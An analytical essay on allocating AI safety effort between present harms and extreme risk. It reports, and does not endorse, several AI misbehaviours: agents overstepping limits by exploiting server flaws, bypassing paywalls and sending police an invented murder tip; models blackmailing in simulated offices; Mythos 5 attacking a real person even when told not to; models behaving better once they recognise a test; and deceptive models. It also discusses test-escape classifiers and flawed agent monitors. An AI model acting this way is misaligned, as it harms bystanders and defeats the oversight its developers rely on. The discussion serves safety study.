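In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw on an outside server, submitted forms on real websites, and accessed data that was supposed to require a fee or a token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

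In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages, used a form to send Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the company is changing its training. Anthropic blames most of the cases on "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given.

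#### What the incidents have in common

None of the agents showed any sign of seeking power for its own sake. They were trying to finish tasks or get good scores, mostly in tests with some safeguards turned off, and AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. So the incidents are weak evidence that AI systems will try to take over, but much better evidence that a capable agent may treat a limit as an obstacle, which would be dangerous in a far more capable system.

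The repairs therefore help with both present-day harms and long-term safety. An agent that stops and reports when it can't proceed won't send false tips to the police, and developers will want the same behaviour in every later model. Controls outside the model help too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier doesn't rely on the model behaving well, although a much more capable model might avoid triggering it.

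### When a fix hides the problem

By contrast, Karnofsky doubted in *What AI companies can do today to help* that early failures would teach the public much about the risks, because "AI misbehavior can be given illusory 'fixes,' and probably will be." An illusory fix removes the behaviour people noticed but not its cause.

Anthropic's work on blackmail shows how hard it is to tell the difference. In 2025 tests set in simulated offices, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, The Jerusalem Post reports. Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have had perfect scores on these tests, but Haiku 4.5 also invented the murder tip. This suggests that a perfect score on one kind of misconduct is a poor guide to other kinds, though it doesn't prove that the blackmail fix was illusory, because inventing a tip is a different failure.

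Anthropic's strategy essay *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that developers will have to align the first human-level systems by trial and error. They would test a model, look for the cause of any warning sign, go back and retrain, then test again. The essay calls for each repair to treat the cause "rather than simply masking the first symptoms". It also warns that the loop itself is risky, because each round favours models that pass the tests, including models whose flaws the tests miss.

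Suppose, for illustration, that the tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject a sound one. If half of training attempts produce a sound model, 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only 5% of attempts produce a sound model, 66% of those that pass are misaligned, so a developer who retrains until a model passes will probably release a misaligned one.

Fixing the cause of a problem raises the share of attempts that produce an aligned model, but only teaching the model to avoid what the tests look for makes the tests less reliable. If the tests catch 50% of misaligned models instead of 90%, a third of the models that pass are misaligned, even when half of all attempts produce aligned ones.

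The essay recommends using many independent tests. With a full set of excellent tests, a developer could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without spoiling them, but with only two or three, a few rounds could spoil them. The essay also predicts that the approach will weaken once AI systems reason about safety much better than people do, and those are the systems to which a safety-focused developer most wants its fixes to transfer.

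### When a model recognises the test

A model that can detect that it is being tested may look safer than it is. AISI's researchers encountered this problem when they investigated the Mythos 5 incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a target the model was allowed to attack. They recorded how often eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead, and the reasons the models gave when they did not.

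| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
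| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but it held back mainly because an attack looked too difficult. This is worrying because a more capable successor would find an attack easier. A developer who looked only at the percentages would rank GPT-5.5 with Opus 5.5, but only Opus 5.5 mostly gave reasons that would still apply to a stronger model.

Anthropic's newer models do far better than Mythos 5, but they are also much more likely to suspect that they are in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A hypothetical model might attack in 60% of runs when it doesn't recognise the test and never when it does. If it came to recognise 95% of tests instead of 2%, its measured attack rate would fall from 59% to 3%, even if its conduct outside tests hadn't changed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push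 Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues don't choose between the two explanations, because their evidence can't separate them.

They also replayed the original incident in simulation, and this produced the most troubling result for anyone hoping that chatbot safety work will transfer to agents. They edited the summary of progress that Mythos 5 was working from, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 additions, it still went on with the attack every time. When the summary also told it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could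 be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

Much present-day safety work teaches chatbots to give good answers to direct questions. Mythos 5 gave good answers to such questions and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. If they are right, developers can't assume that improving a model's chat answers will make their agents safer.

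### Three questions for a proposed project

Nearly any project could help long-run safety a little, so a developer needs a way to tell which ones would help enough. To do this, it can ask three questions, which cover most of what the evidence suggests.

1. Does the present failure have the same cause as one of the feared failures?
2. Would the fix still work on a more capable model, including one that recognises tests?
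3. Would the work teach staff something that a purpose-built experiment would not?

The first question is whether a present-day harm shares a cause with extreme risk, because even a lasting fix for an unrelated problem doesn't reduce that risk. If the cause is shared but the fix won't last, the project is worth doing for long-term safety only if staff learn something they couldn't learn more easily in a laboratory. A developer can study deception, for example, by deliberately building a small deceptive model.

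Work on agents that get around limits does well on all three. Sycophancy and election deepfakes are less obvious.

#### Sycophancy

Sycophancy probably shares a cause with a much worse failure, in which a model assures its supervisors that a dangerous system is safe. A model could learn both behaviors by learning to please whoever rates it. OpenAI's overly flattering GPT-4o update came partly from training on users' approval.

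Some fixes for sycophancy are more likely to last than others. Instructing a model to pay fewer compliments only changes its tone. Changing what the training rewards goes deeper. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment did something similar, in that 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But the experiment measured whether the model gave up a true answer when the user disagreed, which can be scored only if somebody knows the true answer. As models take on work that people can't check, raters will find it harder to tell an honest answer from a pleasing one. A lasting fix would have to work in those cases too.

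Developers also learn things from this work that would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Researchers who build a flattering model for an experiment won't learn how strongly millions of people reward flattery over months of daily use, or how that pressure affects a company's decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back.

A project on sycophancy counts as long-term safety work if it changes what training rewards or finds ways to measure flattery on questions whose answers are hard to check, but not if it only makes the chatbot sound less gushing.

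#### Election deepfakes

Suppose another team wants to stop the company's video generator from making clips of candidates saying things they never said. The person requesting the clip intends to deceive voters and the model does as it is told, so the problem is unrelated to the fear that AI will escape human control. It is more closely related to the fear that a few people will use AI to take power, since someone trying to seize a country might well flood it with fake videos. But the video generator would be a small part of such a plan, and the plotter could easily use another company's.

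The filter itself might remain reasonably effective as video generators improve, because a rule against fabricating statements by a real candidate doesn't depend on how realistic the video is. However, staff would have to keep extending it to new formats, and it would never cover other developers' products.

Most of what the team would learn is specific to the job, such as how to recognise a politician's voice or where satire ends. The exception is what staff would learn from tracing an organised campaign that spreads its requests over hundreds of accounts. They would get practice against opponents with money and a real motive, which colleagues playing the attacker can only imitate, and they could use the same skills against people seeking help with a weapon. That investigation might take a few weeks and would count as long-term safety work. The months of work on the filter would need a business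 or cultural reason, or a place in the baseline.

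## Dividing the safety budget and checking the result

A developer has to judge many projects like these at once, and they compete for the same people. Imagine a company with 100 safety staff that sells a chatbot, an image generator and a coding agent. Eight teams have asked for people, and another group wants to prepare for future systems without working on any current product. The staff numbers below are illustrative.

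### Sorting the eight projects

The managers begin with the baseline. Child-safety filters and crisis responses need eight people each, because a failure can ruin or end a young person's life and several laws already apply. Six people can make the chatbot refuse open requests for scams and malicious code. Another six can protect the model's weights from ordinary criminals, and five can stop the coding agent from deleting customers' records or using passwords nobody gave it.

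The remaining projects need fewer people. Some customers use the model to screen job applicants, so three people check whether it treats groups differently in ways that would break discrimination law. Two test each new model for dangerous flattery before launch, and two add the marks that European law requires on AI-generated images. The baseline takes 40 people in all.

Together the eight teams want another 72, and the managers check each request against the three grounds. Better crisis responses and child-safety filters would reassure parents and reduce lawsuits, so the product team has good reason to hire the 14 engineers this work needs. Safety staff advise those engineers but don't join them.

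The teams working on weight security and agents get all the staff they asked for, because stolen weights and agents that ignore their limits would be far more dangerous with a more capable model.

The managers approve only part of what the misuse and sycophancy teams want. The misuse team would use six people to build a method that detects a disguised purpose across many conversations, and four to halve the number of scams that still get through. The managers approve the six because their method would also catch someone assembling a weapon piece by piece. The sycophancy team would use five people to change what training rewards and three to make the chatbot gush less, so the managers approve only the five.

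The argument about culture justifies having three people trace near misses from every project and tell the other teams what they found. That leaves 20 people for general preparation, such as working out how to check the safety research that AI systems will do.

| Project | Baseline staff | Further request | Added under the restrictive rule | Added by a defender of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
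| Child-safety filters | 8 | 6 | 0 (product team pays) | 3 |
| Crisis responses | 8 | 8 | 0 (product team pays) | 4 |
| Bias audit | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Resistance to misuse prompts | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Labelling of AI images | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Limits on agents' permissions | 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 6 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Tracing near misses | – | – | 3 | 3 |
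| Preparing for future systems | – | – | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 72 | 60 | 60 |

Under the rule, the company turns down requests for 21 people: nine for a fuller bias audit, five for image labels that survive cropping, four for work on scams and three for work on the chatbot's tone. The bias costs the company few sales, because the applicants whom the model ranks unfairly aren't its customers and many never learn that software rejected them. The bias also shares no obvious cause with an AI takeover.

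A defender of work on present harms would fund all nine auditors and all four scam engineers. They would also add seven people to child safety and crisis responses, because product managers may pay only for what courts and customers notice. They would take 12 of these 20 people from general preparation and eight from protecting model weights. Cutting weight protection is risky even for someone who cares only about present harms, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and use it for fraud straight away. Neither side adds anyone to labelling, because labels do little for the victims of fake images.

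So the two sides disagree about 20 people out of 100. An error of 20 people in the baseline would matter just as much. If the baseline took 60 people and the company kept its other approved projects, nobody would be left to prepare for future systems. If it took 20, the company could double the group doing that work.

AI labour could also reduce the disagreement. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, Claude agents reduced social bias cheaply. If agents can do most of the repairs, the auditors would mainly need to find where customers' tools treat people unfairly, which may take three or four people instead of nine.

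### Has AI research sped up threefold?

Clymer advises favouring preparation only until AI has sped up AI software research about threefold, an admittedly arbitrary figure. After that, current systems need more attention, partly because a system that can speed up research can also do so for other, more careless developers. He also expects flaws in current models to start limiting how much reliable work a company can get from them, including safety work.

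*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* offers a guess that a threefold speed-up in software research would make overall AI progress perhaps 1.5 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because progress also depends on computing power. The 1.5 figure is easier to check because the best measurement so far is of overall progress.

That measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this.

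Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is above Clymer's 1.5.

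The result depends on choices in the analysis, though. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, and AI's part of that would be only about 1.3. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the software speed-up from the speed-up in overall progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, because it has to supply all the extra progress. Allowing for doubt about how much of this is due to AI, she estimates a software speed-up of two to three times. She works at METR but had no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version.

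Researchers' labour must have sped up even more, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, which gives

labour speed-up = (software speed-up)².

Doubling software progress with the same chips therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Clymer most likely meant the pace of software progress, which would put Anthropic close to his threefold point. If he meant how much faster researchers work, Anthropic passed that point some time ago.

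Earlier estimates were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, put the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only about 1.15 for overall progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

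| Measure | Estimated speed-up | Clymer's crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress at Anthropic | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Overall progress at Anthropic, AI's part only | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Overall progress, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Overall progress, earlier forum estimate | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Software progress at Anthropic | 2 to 3 | 3 |

Anthropic's own statements also suggest that AI has sped up its research by a factor well above 1.5. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. In its later share prospectus, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires overall progress to double and AI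 to be a plausible cause.

Anthropic has therefore probably passed Clymer's crossover, though the public can't check most of the evidence. The study doesn't show whether other developers have passed it. Waiting for a more exact measurement may not help, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

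### When today's model is the extreme risk

Clymer assumed that current systems would pose little extreme risk before the crossover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much work it takes to argue that a current model is safe enough. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, and that its tests are very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

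In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

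The review was fairly light. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They agreed mainly because the model's abilities were limited, which is worrying because that offers less reassurance with each new model. If safeguards don't improve as fast as abilities do, the same review could reach the opposite conclusion within a year or two.

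In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows that alignment work on a current model can be a condition for selling it. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. Customers would call those faults defects, and safety researchers fear the same faults in far more capable systems.

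Suppose the imaginary company's coding agents now write most of its research code. The company should respond by moving people to work on current systems, so its managers reassign 12 of the 20 people preparing for future systems to monitor these agents. The reassigned staff will have plenty to do. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

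None of this helps the job applicants or the scam victims. Past the crossover, people move from preparing for future catastrophes to preventing present ones, while the bias audit keeps only its baseline three people. A critic who hopes that everyday harms will get more attention as AI advances needs a separate argument for that.

Clymer's advice about speed also changes. He thinks slowing down significantly is likely to be a good strategy at some point after the crossover, and it would free people and chips for safety. If the imaginary company moved 50 of its capability researchers to safety, it would have 150 safety staff and could easily spare the 21 people it turned down. Under the rule, it would still assign all 50 to extreme risk.

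Since nobody can tell exactly when the crossover happens, it makes sense to shift people gradually. If the managers think there is a 70% chance they have passed it, they could move eight of the 12 people now and the rest as the evidence gets stronger. Moving too early does little harm, because people who learn to monitor today's agents will need that skill for later ones. The managers should also review the split more often. If progress is now twice as fast, a plan that needed a yearly review now needs one every six months.

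### What outsiders can measure

People outside a company can't see a staffing table like the one above, so they have to rely on what the company publishes, such as research papers. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities.

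They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment", which removed about half the papers. A language model from OpenAI then judged whether the rest really concerned safety or reliability. This left 1,178, which the researchers used a language model to sort into eight categories. (They give three different names for the model in different places, which makes the work harder to repeat.)

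The best-known result comes from a separate keyword search for high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. It matched 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%). These counts divide each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

The 4% is a share of all generative-AI papers, not only those on safety. Strauss and colleagues also give the proportion of papers in each high-stakes area that count as safety research. Applying those proportions to the companies' papers suggests that about 32 of their 255 safety papers, or 12%, are in high-stakes areas. This estimate is rough because it assumes the proportions are the same for companies and universities, and it counts a paper twice if it falls into two areas.

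The keywords are both too broad and too narrow. The search counted any paper that mentioned finance, though only 18% of those were safety papers. The published list includes "hospital" and "clinician" but nothing for suicide, children or fake sexual images. Other findings need less interpretation. None of the papers on how AI influences people's behaviour covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues also report that research on ethics and bias now gets attention only from universities, which suggests that real companies treat this work much as the imaginary one treats its bias audit.

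#### Why papers don't show spending

The number of papers a company publishes is a poor measure of what it spends. Suppose the imaginary company's 40 baseline staff fix products and publish nothing, while the other 60 publish 30 papers. Someone counting papers would conclude that the company ignores its baseline, even though 40% of the staff work on it. A single paper can also take two people a month or 20 people a year. Companies also hold some results back. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons.

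Computing power is a newer measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research took about 12%.

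The 6% figure covers a single week, and compute is a misleading measure of effort. Alignment experiments on a large model need many chips, while a bias audit mostly needs people. The classifiers that scan customers' conversations probably don't count as research. If the imaginary company's 20 preparation staff used half of its safety compute, someone looking only at chips would think they were half the team. A single total for safety also doesn't show how much went to present-day harms.

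No outsider has confirmed the estimate either. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these. But Bot Mutiny reports that, during METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. There may have been a good reason, but the public still has only the company's own estimate.

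Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter system. Each company would log the chip-hours, kind of work, user and model for every computing job. It would then publish how much compute went to advancing capabilities and how much to everything else. They designed the system to verify a slowdown. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. An auditor could also use the logs to see whether a job trained a misuse classifier or tested an alignment method, and so check compliance with the restrictive rule.

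Precision would be a problem. Dean and Larsen think an audit with extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell 66% from 20%. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is at least as large as the total Anthropic says it spends on safety research, so the audit couldn't confirm that total, let alone how it is divided between present and future risks.

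#### What reviewers add

Outside reviewers can see things that papers and compute totals don't show, and they sometimes catch simple mistakes. When METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that emerged after the report. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

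But reviewers depend on the company. In the October study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from learning anything that would speed them up. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team also received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it.

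Under the restrictive rule, a company could most usefully publish a one-page table of its safety staff by project, with the reason for each allocation and a reviewer's confirmation. This would reveal far fewer trade secrets than the data METR needed. The table should also list the projects the company turned down, so that readers can at least dispute a decision such as refusing to assign nine people to a bias audit.

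### How the rule goes wrong

Managers can follow the restrictive rule on paper but defeat its purpose, probably most often by calling every product fix long-term safety. The three people who wanted to make the chatbot gush less could say they were studying deception, and a busy manager might agree. One sign of this relabeling is that the company never refuses a project. An outsider can ask to see the last two refusals and the results of testing last year's fixes on this year's model. If a company classes 30 fixes as long-term work but has tested none of them on a newer model, it has no evidence that they belong in that category.

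A company can also leave its baseline undefined, then claim after each incident that the product met its standards, and nobody can contradict it. A proper baseline specifies a failure rate, the group it protects and a date, and the company writes it down before testing begins. Vague phrases such as "industry-leading protections" and limits that change soon after a product misses them are warning signs. X was an extreme case, because its published risk assessments never covered Grok.

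Harms that are unprofitable to fix may end up with nobody responsible for them. In the example, safety managers leave 14 places to the product team, which may fill only five. Both can then truthfully say they followed the rule. An outsider can check for this by comparing the harms in the company's risk assessment with the people and budgets assigned to them. If a harm has been on the list for two years without an owner, the company has decided to accept it, whether or not anyone said so openly. Discrimination by customers' hiring tools is a likely candidate, since the people it hurts can seldom trace the harm back to the model.

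Preparation needs checking too. The 20 people working on future systems could spend three years on a method that never works, and no user would complain. A warning sign is that a project's leaders can't name a result that would make them stop. The company could require each preparation team to predict what it will have shown in six months, and reassign the staff if the team misses its prediction twice. Some good long-term research would fail that test, so managers should allow exceptions but have to explain them.

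Finally, a company may keep its old split after the reasons for it no longer apply. This is easy to spot when the company tells investors that AI is transforming its research but still treats current models as harmless in its safety plan. Outsiders should also watch for changes to the thresholds. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, lists a change to its threshold for automated research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but if it loosens the threshold each time a measurement gets close, it will never have to change what its staff do.
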